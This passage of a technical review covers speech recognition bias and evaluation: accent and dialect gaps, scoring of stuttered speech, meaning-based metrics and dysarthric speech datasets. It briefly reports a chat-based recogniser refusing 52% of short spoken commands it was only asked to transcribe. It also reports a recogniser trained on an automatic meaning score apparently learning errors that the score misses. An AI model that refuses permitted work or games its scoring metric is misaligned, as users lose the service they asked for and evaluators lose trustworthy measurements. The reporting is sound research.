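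Koenecke and colleagues used three tests to separate them. The first concerned vocabulary, because a service with a fixed word list cannot write a word that is not on it. The researchers listed every word that each service had written in any transcript, and these lists covered 98% to 99% of the words each group had said.

The second test measured how predictable the wording was. The companies' language models are secret, so the researchers used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity of the human transcripts:

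perplexity = exp [ −1/(N − 1) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x₁ to x_N are the words of a snippet, and the sum runs from the second word to the last. Perplexity is roughly the number of words that could plausibly come next, so a low value means predictable text. With GPT-2 it was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, and it was also lower for Black speakers with the other two models, probably in part because they used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280). Individual dialect constructions were much less predictable, however. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

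For the third test, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Microsoft's service had an error rate of 13% on the Black speakers' versions and 7% on the white speakers', and Apple's had 28% and 12%. Since the words were identical, the difference must come from how they sounded. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were the main problem and that the companies had probably trained them on too little speech from Black people.

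That conclusion is convincing for ordinary sentences. But a phrase that speakers from both groups happened to word identically is unlikely to contain grammar found only in the dialect, so the test can't show how much such grammar increases errors when it occurs.

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how accurately speech recognition systems transcribed the habitual "be", as in "I be in my office by 7:30". They sorted 3,350 instances of "be" in CORAAL by hand, finding 376 habitual ones, and ran the audio through Google's service and DeepSpeech, an open system whose training data included Switchboard and Fisher. A "be" counted as correct only if the transcript kept its grammatical role, so transcribing the example as "I'll be in my office" was an error. The table gives the percentage of correct instances, first with only the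 utterance as input and then with the speaker's whole turn.

| Type of "be" | Google, utterance | Google, whole turn | DeepSpeech, utterance | DeepSpeech, whole turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 33 | 29 | 8 | 15 |
| Any other | 72 | 77 | 39 | 49 |

The habitual "be" sounds like any other "be", and the difference in error rates remained after Martin and Tang controlled for noise and speed of speech, so its grammar is the likely cause. With more context, Google's service did better on ordinary instances of "be" and slightly worse on habitual ones. This would be expected if context pulls the transcript towards standard English, although DeepSpeech improved on both.

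The errors also spread to neighbouring words. Google's error rate for the words just before a habitual "be" was 55%, compared with 37% before any other "be". For the words after it, the rates were 48% and 35%. Martin and Tang use the phrase "melting ice" to show how one mistake can lead to the next. If a recogniser mishears "melting" as "cooking", "rice" becomes a better guess than "ice".

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* compares a pronunciation feature, the dropped consonant in "tes'", with a grammatical feature, the missing "is" or "are" in sentences like "she happy", across 10,036 CORAAL utterances. The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while the dropped consonant mostly affected only the word it occurred in. When an utterance contained both, their effects added together without reinforcing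 each other.

The consonant result is less certain. Two people who listened to the same 2,714 words agreed on whether the consonant was there in only 60% of them, little better than chance. The software that did the labelling was no more reliable. Noisy labels usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The five recognisers were also small or old open models, including the smallest English version of Whisper.

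This result is compatible with Koenecke and colleagues' conclusion. Their linguist counted an average of 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features per snippet. A grammatical feature may cause more errors each time it occurs, but pronunciation can still cause most of the errors because its features are seven times as common.

### Recording equipment, region and transcripts

Part of the 2020 gap may come from differences in recording equipment rather than dialect. Interviewers in Princeville recorded on cassette in 2004, while those at the other sites used digital equipment at least ten years later. Koenecke and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect their main results.

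*Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) examined whether recording quality could account for differences in error rates. Whisper had an error rate of 56% on the Princeville recordings, about twice its rate on interviews from two places in Georgia. On 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a documentary film with professional sound, its error rate was 29%.

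Poor tape could therefore account for almost half of the errors in Princeville. The film is an imperfect comparison, because film-makers probably choose people who speak clearly and cut what viewers would not understand. But tape quality cannot explain the whole racial gap. The Washington interviews in the 2020 study were recorded digitally in 2016, and their median error rate was still 31%, compared with 15% and 18% in California.

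Region is another possible explanation, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the East. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed this difference by using speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest, recorded under the same conditions. Speakers read single words inside the sentence "write ___ today", so grammar could not differ either. Averaged over four commercial services from 2022, the error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for Yakama (Native American) speakers. IBM's service had a 21% error rate for both African American and white speakers. With only four speakers per group, the study is weak evidence on the size of the gap.

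Topic seems to matter less. The services had trouble with local names such as "Tarboro" and "Yurok", but removing the snippets with hard-to-spell city names did not meaningfully change the 2020 results. The perplexity test also suggests that the Black speakers' wording was easier to predict than the white speakers'.

Errors in the reference transcripts are harder to rule out. A transcriber who does not know the dialect may write "he's a pastor" when the speaker said "he a pastor". Scoring then counts an error against a recogniser that gets the sentence right, but not against one that makes the transcriber's mistake, so the measured gap could be too large or too small. CORAAL's transcribers did not add verbs that speakers left out, but they used standard spelling regardless of pronunciation, so a recogniser that writes "test" for "tes'" is not marked wrong. They marked something as unintelligible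 in 16% of the snippets, compared with 11% in the Californian interviews. Excluding those snippets barely changed the 2020 results.

### Accented English from around the world

Regional and second-language accents have their own test sets. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) describes EdAcc, nearly 40 hours of video calls between people who know each other. The speakers are aged 18 to 65, and together they have 51 first languages and more than 40 self-described accents. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and later through an online freelancing platform, and had professionals transcribe the calls.

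The table sets each system's word error rate on EdAcc beside its rate on LibriSpeech, the audiobook test. All figures are in per cent.

| System (2023) | EdAcc | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 19.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Unnamed commercial service | 18.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 36.1 | 2.9 | 5.6 |

Whisper made seven times as many errors on EdAcc as on LibriSpeech's clean audiobooks. LibriSpeech results also don't show how much worse wav2vec 2.0, an open research model, is than Whisper on conversation. Accent is only one reason for Whisper's extra errors on EdAcc, which consists of casual conversations with both voices on one audio channel. Comparisons between accents within EdAcc are fairer, and all the systems did worse on its Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian speakers than on the others.

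Error rates for English vary widely between African countries. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports error rates for Microsoft's Azure service of 17.6% for Kenya, 19.3% for Uganda, 23.0% for Ghana, 25.1% for South Africa and 26.4% for Nigeria. An earlier Microsoft service had error rates of 4.5% to 8.6% on the Switchboard calls, depending on the scoring. Most models tested in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* had error rates above 40% on its sets of names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

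Accent labels can also be misleading. Svarah, a test of Indian English, has a category for Nepali accents, but according to *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), the speakers in that category are from India, not Nepal.

The cleanest comparison between accents is in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), which uses 128.6 hours of recordings from 156 people with 14 accents, 10 to 16 people per accent. In each call, two people improvised a conversation between a customer and an agent. The topics, recording software and scoring were the same for everyone, and none of the audio had been public before, so it cannot have been in any model's training data.

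Beck and colleagues also took unusual care with the reference transcripts. Their transcribers had to be native English speakers or demonstrably familiar with the accent. They then ran a recogniser that was biased towards agreeing with each finished transcript, and flagged the 10% of segments where its output still clearly differed. People listened to these segments again without seeing the recogniser's output and found small mistakes in about 40% of them.

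Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest average error rate of the 12 open models in this test, at 8.3%. Its rate was 4.7% for Australians, 5.0% for speakers of general American English, 9.2% for British speakers, 10.3% for both Indian and Chinese speakers, 10.9% for Singaporeans and 11.1% for Scots, more than twice the Australian rate.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

The answer can depend on whether one measures the absolute gap, which is the difference between two error rates in percentage points, or the relative gap, which is their ratio. The table compares Qwen3-ASR with Whisper Large v2, a 2022 model, on Beck and colleagues' recordings. Both gaps are measured against general American English.

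| Accent | Whisper WER (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio | Qwen3 WER (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General American | 11.0 | – | – | 5.0 | – | – |
| African American | 14.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Scottish | 17.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Singaporean | 15.9 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| Indian | 33.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

With the newer model, the gap between African American and general American speakers is smaller in absolute terms but larger as a ratio. An African American speaker now has 22 more errors to correct per thousand words than a general American speaker, down from 36. But errors fell by 55% for general American speakers and by 51% for African American speakers, so the ratio rose. The ratio for Scots rose much more, because their error rate fell by only about a third. The gap widened on both measures for Singaporeans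 and narrowed on both for Indians.

The absolute gap in error rates matters more to someone correcting a transcript, because it measures the extra work. The ratio is better for judging whether progress reaches everyone equally, but it becomes unstable when error rates are very low. For example, error rates of 1% and 0.5% give a ratio of two, but few people would notice the difference.

It is difficult to say whether the gap between Black and white Americans has closed since 2020. Across the 12 models, error rates were 2.1 to 5.4 points higher for African American speakers than for general American speakers, or 1.3 to 1.55 times as high. In 2020 the gap was 16 points, and the ratio was 1.8. Some of this improvement probably comes from differences in the recordings. People playing a call-centre agent may speak more formally than people being interviewed about their lives. Nine of the ten African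 American speakers were also women, whereas Black men had the highest error rates in 2020.

To look for a trend, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on the same eight sets of accented recordings. In some sets everybody reads the same text, such as a passage from *The Little Prince*, so differences in topic don't affect the results. For each set they calculated the gap in error rate, in percentage points, between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the whole period, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American English.

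The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of them, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English did 10 points worse on it than on American English. In the other, which contains British and Irish accents, the gap widened again over the last four releases.

A test of only 16 systems can miss a moderate trend, so the lack of significant trends doesn't prove that nothing improved. The systems also had different purposes. The worst setback, a 65-point rise in error rate on sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, came with MMS, which Meta built to cover over a thousand languages. Nobody who wanted accurate English would have switched to MMS from the preceding system on the list, a version of Whisper.

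Metzger and colleagues make a good case for why such setbacks go unnoticed. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports on these systems took accents into account, while every system was tested at least once with American speakers. In all eight sets, when a newer system was worse than an older one, the average loss was larger for the badly served accent than for the standard one.

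*GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which has ten hours of new recordings for each of six accents, including Indian, Filipino and Scottish, also reports substantial gaps. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that error rates have fallen for nearly everyone and that the absolute gap has probably shrunk for African American speakers. It does not show that the gap has reliably narrowed for the accents with the highest error rates.

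### Training on accented speech

More ordinary training data does not seem to be enough to eliminate the errors that dialect features cause. In the CORAAL comparison of dropped consonants and missing verbs, larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors from each dialect feature did not consistently decrease.

Targeted data helps. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a program that recognises dialects to select audio for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The error rate on African American English fell by 7.7% of its previous value, and the disparity with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. These figures are consistent if the initial disparity was modest. For example, if the error rates were 10% for African American English and 8% for mainstream American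 English, cutting the first by 7.7% would lower it to about 9.2% and shrink the gap from 2 points to about 1.2, or by nearly 40%.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for British accents in a financial voice assistant, where fine-tuning closed much of the gap between a small model that transcribes live speech and larger models that process finished recordings.

Fine-tuning rarely removes an accuracy gap completely. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that transcribed recordings of Black and white tutors and rated the quality of their teaching talk. The Black tutors scored higher when the software rated human transcripts, but that advantage disappeared with machine transcripts. Fine-tuning the recogniser on Black speech reduced the bias and its effect on the ratings, but the software still underrated the Black tutors.

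The gains may not carry over to new recordings either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on CORAAL and lowered its average error rate from 34% to 27% on other utterances from the same collection. They split the collection by utterance, so the training and test data probably share speakers. They also left the encoder, the part that processes sound, unchanged, although pronunciation is probably the larger problem. On the film about Princeville, the fine-tuned model's error rate was 82%, almost three times that of the original Whisper.

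## How disfluent and impaired speech is scored

Scoring usually assumes that each sentence has one correct transcript. Speech with many disfluencies can have two, because what a person said may differ from what they meant to say.

Suppose someone who stutters says "call call call my my sister" to a phone, and the recogniser writes "call my sister". A verbatim transcript, which keeps repetitions and other disfluencies, has six words. The recogniser missed three of them, so its word error rate (WER) against that transcript is 50%. Against an intended transcript, which contains only what the speaker meant to say, its WER is 0%. A second recogniser that wrote all six words would have a WER of 0% against the verbatim transcript and 100% against the intended one, because it added three words to a three-word sentence.

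NIST's rules for scoring telephone calls make "um" and broken-off words optional, but they count an error when the system leaves out a repeated word. This has little effect on the score for a caller who repeats a word now and then, but it can determine the score for someone who repeats every other word.

### Who needs which transcript

People dictating an email or giving a command to a voice assistant want the system to recognize the words they intended. A speech-language pathologist assessing a stutter needs the repetitions, since they show which sounds cause trouble. A verbatim court record also keeps hesitations and false starts, because lawyers may later argue about how a witness answered.

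Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The adults who stutter preferred intended transcripts, while the pathologists preferred verbatim ones. The researchers also reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech. Of those on speech recognition, about 59% aimed at intended transcripts, mostly without saying so, and the target was unclear in about 7%.

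The choice of reference transcript can change which system ranks first. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran 11 open recognisers on 3,430 excerpts from interviews with people who stutter and scored every transcript against both references. The table shows the five recognisers that did best on intended speech, with each one's rank among the 11 in brackets.

| System | WER, intended reference (%) | WER, verbatim reference (%) |
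|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9 (1st) | 22.0 (2nd) |
| Whisper Large v3 | 16.1 (2nd) | 25.0 (3rd) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8 (3rd) | 28.3 (6th) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.6 (4th) | 25.5 (4th) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4 (5th) | 17.2 (1st) |

Canary and Whisper have a decoder that bases each word partly on the text so far, which favours fluent sentences and tends to remove repetitions. The CTC model transcribes each moment of sound without using its earlier output, so a repeated word is more likely to stay in the transcript. The NVIDIA models were trained on largely the same recordings, so their design is a likely cause of the difference. Design is not the whole explanation, because one system with a decoder, from the SpeechBrain project, did worse on the intended reference (72.6%) than on the verbatim one (62.1%).

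Both designs fail on some stutters. One speaker said "I had the th the th th therapy", meaning "I had therapy". Canary output "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", and the CTC model output "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi". Under both references, stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, while repeated parts of words and repeated groups of syllables caused the most.

### The rule of the 2025 challenge

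The organisers of the Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 competition did not choose between the two references. Zheng and colleagues describe a rule that compares each transcript with both and keeps the lower error rate. For utterance i,

WERᵢ = min(1, Eᵢᵥ / Nᵢᵥ, Eᵢₙ / Nᵢₙ)

where E is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions, N is the number of words in the reference, v stands for the verbatim reference and n for the intended one. The 1 caps the rate at 100%. The score for the whole test is

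WER = Σ WERᵢ Nᵢ* / Σ Nᵢ*

where Nᵢ* is the length of the reference that gave the lower rate. Long utterances therefore count for more than short ones.

Under this rule, "call my sister" and "call call call my my sister" are both perfect transcripts of the example. "Call call my sister" has a WER of 33% whichever reference the program uses, since it omits two words from the six-word reference and adds one to the three-word reference. To score perfectly, a system has to remove all the repetitions in an utterance or keep them all.

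This scoring method is fair in a competition, where the transcripts have no stated purpose. It is less useful to someone choosing a product, because a recogniser that removes repetitions from one sentence and keeps them in the next can still get a perfect score.

The second reference made little difference in this competition. The baseline system was an unmodified version of Whisper, and 11.9% of its transcripts had a lower error rate against the intended reference, 3.5% had a lower one against the verbatim reference, and the rest had the same error rate against both. Most of the speakers had Parkinson's disease, and many utterances contained no disfluencies. The choice of reference would matter far more often with recordings of people who stutter.

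The references also include transcribers' guesses. Transcribers marked words they were unsure of, but the organisers removed the marks and kept the words, whereas NIST had made such words optional. If a transcriber guessed wrong about a person whose speech is hard to follow, a recogniser that got the word right would be marked wrong.

### What the cap hides

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in a loop on one eight-word sentence and wrote about 4,019 words, a word error rate (WER) of roughly 50,000%. Without a cap on WER, this one output would have raised the system's average across the 284 utterances by speakers with severe dysarthria by about 176 percentage points.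 With the cap, that average was 69%.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for capping. The length of such a loop depends mainly on how much text developers allow the system to write, which is unrelated to how well it recognises speech.

But a capped score treats very different failures alike. A blank transcript has a WER of 100%, and the cap gives the 4,019 words the same score. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned "Usually minus several buttons" into something resembling Welsh, which also scores 100%. The speaker would notice a blank at once and try again, but a hallucination (fluent text that matches nothing the speaker said) might be sent as a message.

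Averages also hide how unevenly the systems perform. Across the eight systems Alsayegh and Masood tested, 27.8% of the transcripts of severely dysarthric speech were at the cap, while 9.9% were perfect. The share at the cap ranged from about 15% for AssemblyAI's service to about 38% for GPT-4o Mini. A speaker with an average WER of 60% therefore gets a mixture of usable and useless sentences, rather than about four correct words in ten in every sentence.

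Moure and colleagues therefore also report how often a transcript's WER exceeded 100% before capping. In their test on speech from the Speech Accessibility Project, this share ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, to 27.9% for NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3. Much of Audio Flamingo's share came from transcripts that opened with "The spoken content of the audio is", a phrase longer than many of the spoken commands. Instructing the model to write only the transcript lowered its capped WER from 49.6% to 16.2%.

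Moure and colleagues count every output with an error rate above 100% as a hallucination. This definition includes correct transcripts with a long introduction and misses invented sentences of about the right length. It finds loops well, but someone still has to read the transcripts to find more believable invented text.

### SemScore

Some transcripts have a terrible WER but are easy to understand. One recogniser wrote "set the air conditioning conditi conditioning to seeseventy se e ee seent eigeight", which has a WER of 100%, though most readers would set the thermostat correctly. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a score for such cases, and the competition used it, under the name SemScore, alongside WER:

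SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × embedding similarity + 0.32 × sound similarity

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. A language model trained on labelled pairs of sentences estimates the probability that the reference and the transcript entail each other. This part is meant to catch contradictions, such as transcribing "The project deadline is not flexible" as "The project deadline is flexible".

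Embedding similarity comes from BERTScore, an existing measure. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. Words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. BERTScore pairs each word with the closest one in the other text and averages the similarity of the pairs, so replacing "medication" with "medicine" should lower the score much less than replacing it with "celebration". But the two contradictory sentences about the deadline had a BERTScore similarity of 0.87, so the measure is not enough on its own.

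The third part compares how the texts sound, using an old code called Soundex. It keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. "Sister" becomes S236 and "system" S235. The idea is that readers can often recover a word from one that sounds like it. The risk is that "call my system" gets most of the credit for sounding like "call my sister", even though a reader may not be able to tell whom to call.

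To set the weights, six people rated 100 transcripts from the Speech Accessibility Project, each paired with its reference, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how understandable the transcript was and how well it kept the meaning. The raters largely agreed, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.93. The researchers then used linear regression to find the weights that brought the combined score closest to the average human rating. They fitted the weights on 80 pairs and tested them on the other 20, repeating this until every pair had been in a test group. The combined score's correlation with the ratings was 0.89, higher than that of WER or any of the three parts alone. The published weights come from a final fit to all 100 pairs.

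That is a good result, but the sample was small. The raters also saw the correct text next to the transcript, which makes a garbled sentence much easier to understand. The 0.89 may therefore not hold for a friend who receives only the transcript as a text message.

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which SemScore and WER disagree. The reference is "how do you spell exercise".

| Transcript | WER (%) | SemScore |
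|---|---|---|
| how do you feel exercise | 20 | 41.84 |
| how to spell exercise | 40 | 90.36 |

The first transcript has only one wrong word, but that word is essential to the question. The second has two errors, but a voice assistant would probably still give the right answer. As with WER, the organisers compared each transcript with both references and kept the better result, here the higher SemScore.

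### Why the rankings barely change

Disagreements of this kind mostly disappear when scores are averaged. Across 29 of the competition's systems, WER and SemScore had a correlation of −0.96 (negative because lower WER and higher SemScore are better). The same three teams came first, second and third on both measures. Seven of the 22 teams got their best WER and their best SemScore from different submissions, but the two submissions differed by only about one point on either measure.

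One reason is that systems with fewer errors overall usually make fewer of every kind, including those that ruin the meaning. The competition's best systems were also similar because they all adapted large existing recognisers using the same recordings.

The measures can disagree more when the systems being compared differ more. Phukon and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model they had fine-tuned on dysarthric speech. The wav2vec model had the lower WER, 23.3% against 24.6%, and its wrong words sounded more like the right ones. Whisper had the better BERTScore, 0.74 against 0.69. Whisper seems to turn unclear speech into plausible sentences, while the fine-tuned model stays closer to the sounds.

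High-WER transcripts that keep the meaning also seem to be rare, at least by BERTScore. Of the 1,857 transcripts that Alsayegh and Masood found with a WER of 50% or more, only 23 had a BERTScore of at least 70 out of 100. Single transcripts are still worth checking for meaning, but a developer choosing among similar recognisers will rarely learn more from SemScore than from WER.

### Other measures of meaning

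Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar (2024), in *SeMaScore*, proposed another measure for atypical speech. It divides the two texts into matching segments and combines an error rate with embedding similarity for each segment. In their benchmark of stuttered speech, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki compared it with BERTScore on short phrases:

| Speaker meant | Transcript | WER (%) | SeMaScore | BERTScore |
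|---|---|---|---|---|
| twenty percent environmental | 20 percent environmental | 33 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| you're a bully | your your bullet | 100 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| to callier center | to calgary center | 33 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| to callier center | to cali or centers | 100 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

BERTScore handles the number well, but it scores "your your bullet" too high and gives both wrong names the same score. SeMaScore scores the harmless "20" lower than "calgary", an error that could send someone to another country. All such measures have difficulty with names, because a name gives little information about what it refers to. Its similarity to another name therefore doesn't show whether the listener will find the right place or person.

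Researchers increasingly have a language model judge the transcripts. Google did this for Project Euphonia, its collection of recordings from people with speech impairments. *Assessing ASR performance with meaning preservation* (Tomanek and Martín, 2024) describes 4,731 pairs of correct and faulty transcripts, each with a human label for whether the meaning survived. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation and testing. The model scores each new pair for whether the meaning survived. Its area under the curve was 0.90, meaning it scored a transcript that kept the meaning above one that lost it about 90% of the time. A much smaller model reached 0.88, and about 0.89 on French and Spanish transcripts, although all its training examples were in English.

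This kind of judgement helps determine whether a recogniser is good enough for a particular person to use, which rankings don't show. Tomanek, Cave and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as a Proxy For Human Evaluation*, used their judge to decide which personalised recognisers to release to testers and to tell the testers how well to expect the recognisers to work.

Later models are good at comparing transcripts of ordinary speech. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026), the best models chose the same transcript from a pair as human annotators did in 92–94% of cases, compared with 63% when the choice was based on WER. But a model's choice can depend on which transcript comes first. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by swapping the order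 and combining the answers from several rounds. *SMART* (2026) identifies which individual errors change a transcript's meaning, so developers can see what to fix.

An automatic score for preserved meaning may also become less reliable when developers train a recogniser to raise it. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two versions of a recogniser, only one of which was trained with such a score as part of its goal. A speech-language pathologist checked 220 examples and gave an average rating for preserved meaning of 29% to the version trained without the score and 40% to the version trained with it. The pathologist and the automatic score agreed 86% of the time on the first version and 81% on the second. With 220 examples this difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the recogniser had also learned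 to make errors that the score misses.

Errors that look right are a particular danger for people whose speech is hard to follow, because recognisers tend to fill gaps with plausible words. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost". BERTScore rightly gave this a low score, 35 out of 100, but it gave −5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's garbled version of another sentence, which had "on and on and on" in the middle. A reader would see that the garbled sentence was wrong and ask again, but would have no reason to doubt the one about soldiers. The measures described here all compare a transcript with the correct one, and none estimates whether a reader without the correct transcript would notice the mistake.

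Moure and colleagues raise the same concern about software that makes transcripts more fluent, especially when it speaks for someone who has difficulty speaking. Correction can also introduce more obvious errors. Phukon and colleagues asked GPT-4 to correct "open gulamnba", a recogniser's attempt at "open Duolingo". The model kept the wrong name and added "open gym NBA", which raised the WER from 50% to 300%.

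### Short commands

Commands of one or two words are the hardest to score for meaning. An embedding depends on the surrounding words, and "stop" on its own has none, while entailment models are trained on whole sentences. Soundex does not help either, since "no" and "now" have the same code, N000. Alsayegh and Masood excluded utterances of fewer than three words because they wanted to test connected speech. That was reasonable for their purpose, but people who control their lights or wheelchairs by voice depend on such short commands.

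Recognisers built on chat models can also respond to a spoken command instead of transcribing it. When Moure and colleagues added a clinical description of the speaker to the instructions for Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model refused 52% of the short assistant commands, with replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request".

Testers can score spoken commands by checking what the software would do with the transcript. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) scores dysarthric speech partly by measuring whether a program that reads the transcript identifies the right kind of request and the right details. The transcript "Call my system" would pass the first check, since it is still a request to make a call, but fail the second, because it doesn't identify whom to call.

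## Error rates for people with speech disabilities

Speech recognition has improved more slowly for people with dysarthria than for other people. According to Zheng and colleagues, between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three on dysarthric speech and by a factor of five on speech without dysarthria. Today's systems make few errors on mildly impaired speech but get at least half the words wrong when the impairment is severe. Error rates for moderately impaired speech depend heavily on whose recordings the researchers used.

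### Four collections of recordings

The 16 speakers in UA-Speech have cerebral palsy and read single words, such as digits, the radio alphabet and computer commands. They read largely the same list, so researchers can compare speakers, but a system trained on some speakers and tested on others will already have been trained on many of the test words. The results are a reasonable guide to voice control with a small vocabulary but a poor one to dictation, where a recogniser can use the rest of the sentence to work out an unclear word.

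TORGO has recordings of eight speakers with dysarthria (five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS) and seven without. They read words, sentences and short passages into a head-worn microphone, so the sound is clean. Alsayegh and Masood used only utterances of at least three words, which left 732 of the 3,154 recordings from the dysarthric speakers. Two of these speakers are labeled mild, two moderate and four severe, without a standard clinical assessment. With two to four speakers per level, one unusual speaker can change the result for that level.

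Google's Project Euphonia had collected more than a million recorded utterances by 2021, most of them read phrases. The collection is not public, so other researchers cannot run their own systems on it. It focuses on conditions such as dysarthria. *Lost in Transcription* (2024) criticises efforts of this kind for often neglecting stuttering.

The Speech Accessibility Project is the largest collection of atypical speech that outside researchers can use. The 2025 competition used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. By 2026, Moure and colleagues counted 959 speakers. Participants record themselves at home on their own devices, so the audio resembles what a dictation program would receive. They read commands and sentences aloud and answer prompts such as "Tell us about your hobbies" in their own words.

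Most of the competition data comes from people with Parkinson's disease because the project recruited only them from April to December 2023, when most of the recording took place. Many participants also read the same text, and only 8,043 of the 17,752 utterances in the second test set had wording that did not occur in the training data.

The project has few speakers who are very hard to understand. Speech-language pathologists rate some of the recordings from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe) on features such as pitch, rate and intelligibility. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision*, a 2026 study of these ratings, shows that the intelligibility scores are heavily concentrated at 1. People whom strangers cannot understand may be less likely to volunteer, or less able to complete a long recording session alone.

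### Parkinson's disease, ALS, Down syndrome and cerebral palsy

The organisers of the 2025 competition first ran existing recognisers without further training to give the teams a baseline. The table shows some of the results on the two test sets. SemScore measures how well a transcript keeps the meaning, and higher is better.

| Unadapted system | WER, test 1 (%) | WER, test 2 (%) | SemScore, test 1 | SemScore, test 2 |
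|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 14.97 | 17.82 | 82.3 | 75.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 21.06 | 22.81 | 81.8 | 75.9 |
| Whisper base, English only | 20.87 | 24.49 | 73.7 | 68.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, robust version | 22.80 | 26.55 | 74.9 | 68.8 |

Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate five to six points higher than the older large-v2. Their SemScores were almost the same, so the additional errors apparently changed the meaning little. Some may have been differences in formatting, such as writing "20" for "twenty".

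On the second test set, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 17.1% for people with Parkinson's disease and 16.9% for people with ALS. Error rates varied far more between individual speakers than between these two groups. The average over speakers with Parkinson's disease was 18.5%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. The organisers did not report the other three conditions separately because the set had too few speakers with them.

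Moure and colleagues compared 25 unadapted systems on 11,218 recordings that pathologists had rated, about 3% of the project's data. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR had the lowest overall error rate, 13.4%. The table gives error rates in per cent for four of the better systems and one old model.

| System | All | Parkinson's disease | ALS | Down syndrome | Cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 13.4 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 22.7 | 33.3 |
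| Qwen3-Omni | 13.8 | 6.8 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 36.5 |
| Voxtral Small | 13.9 | 7.5 | 18.3 | 25.7 | 34.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.4 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 34.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 48.6 | 59.8 | 68.8 |

The overall figure mostly reflects Parkinson's disease, which accounts for 7,504 of the 11,218 recordings. The rated recordings come from 249 speakers with Parkinson's disease, 97 with cerebral palsy, 70 with ALS and only 21 with Down syndrome, and none come from people who had a stroke. If the four conditions were weighted equally, the best system's error rate would be about 20%.

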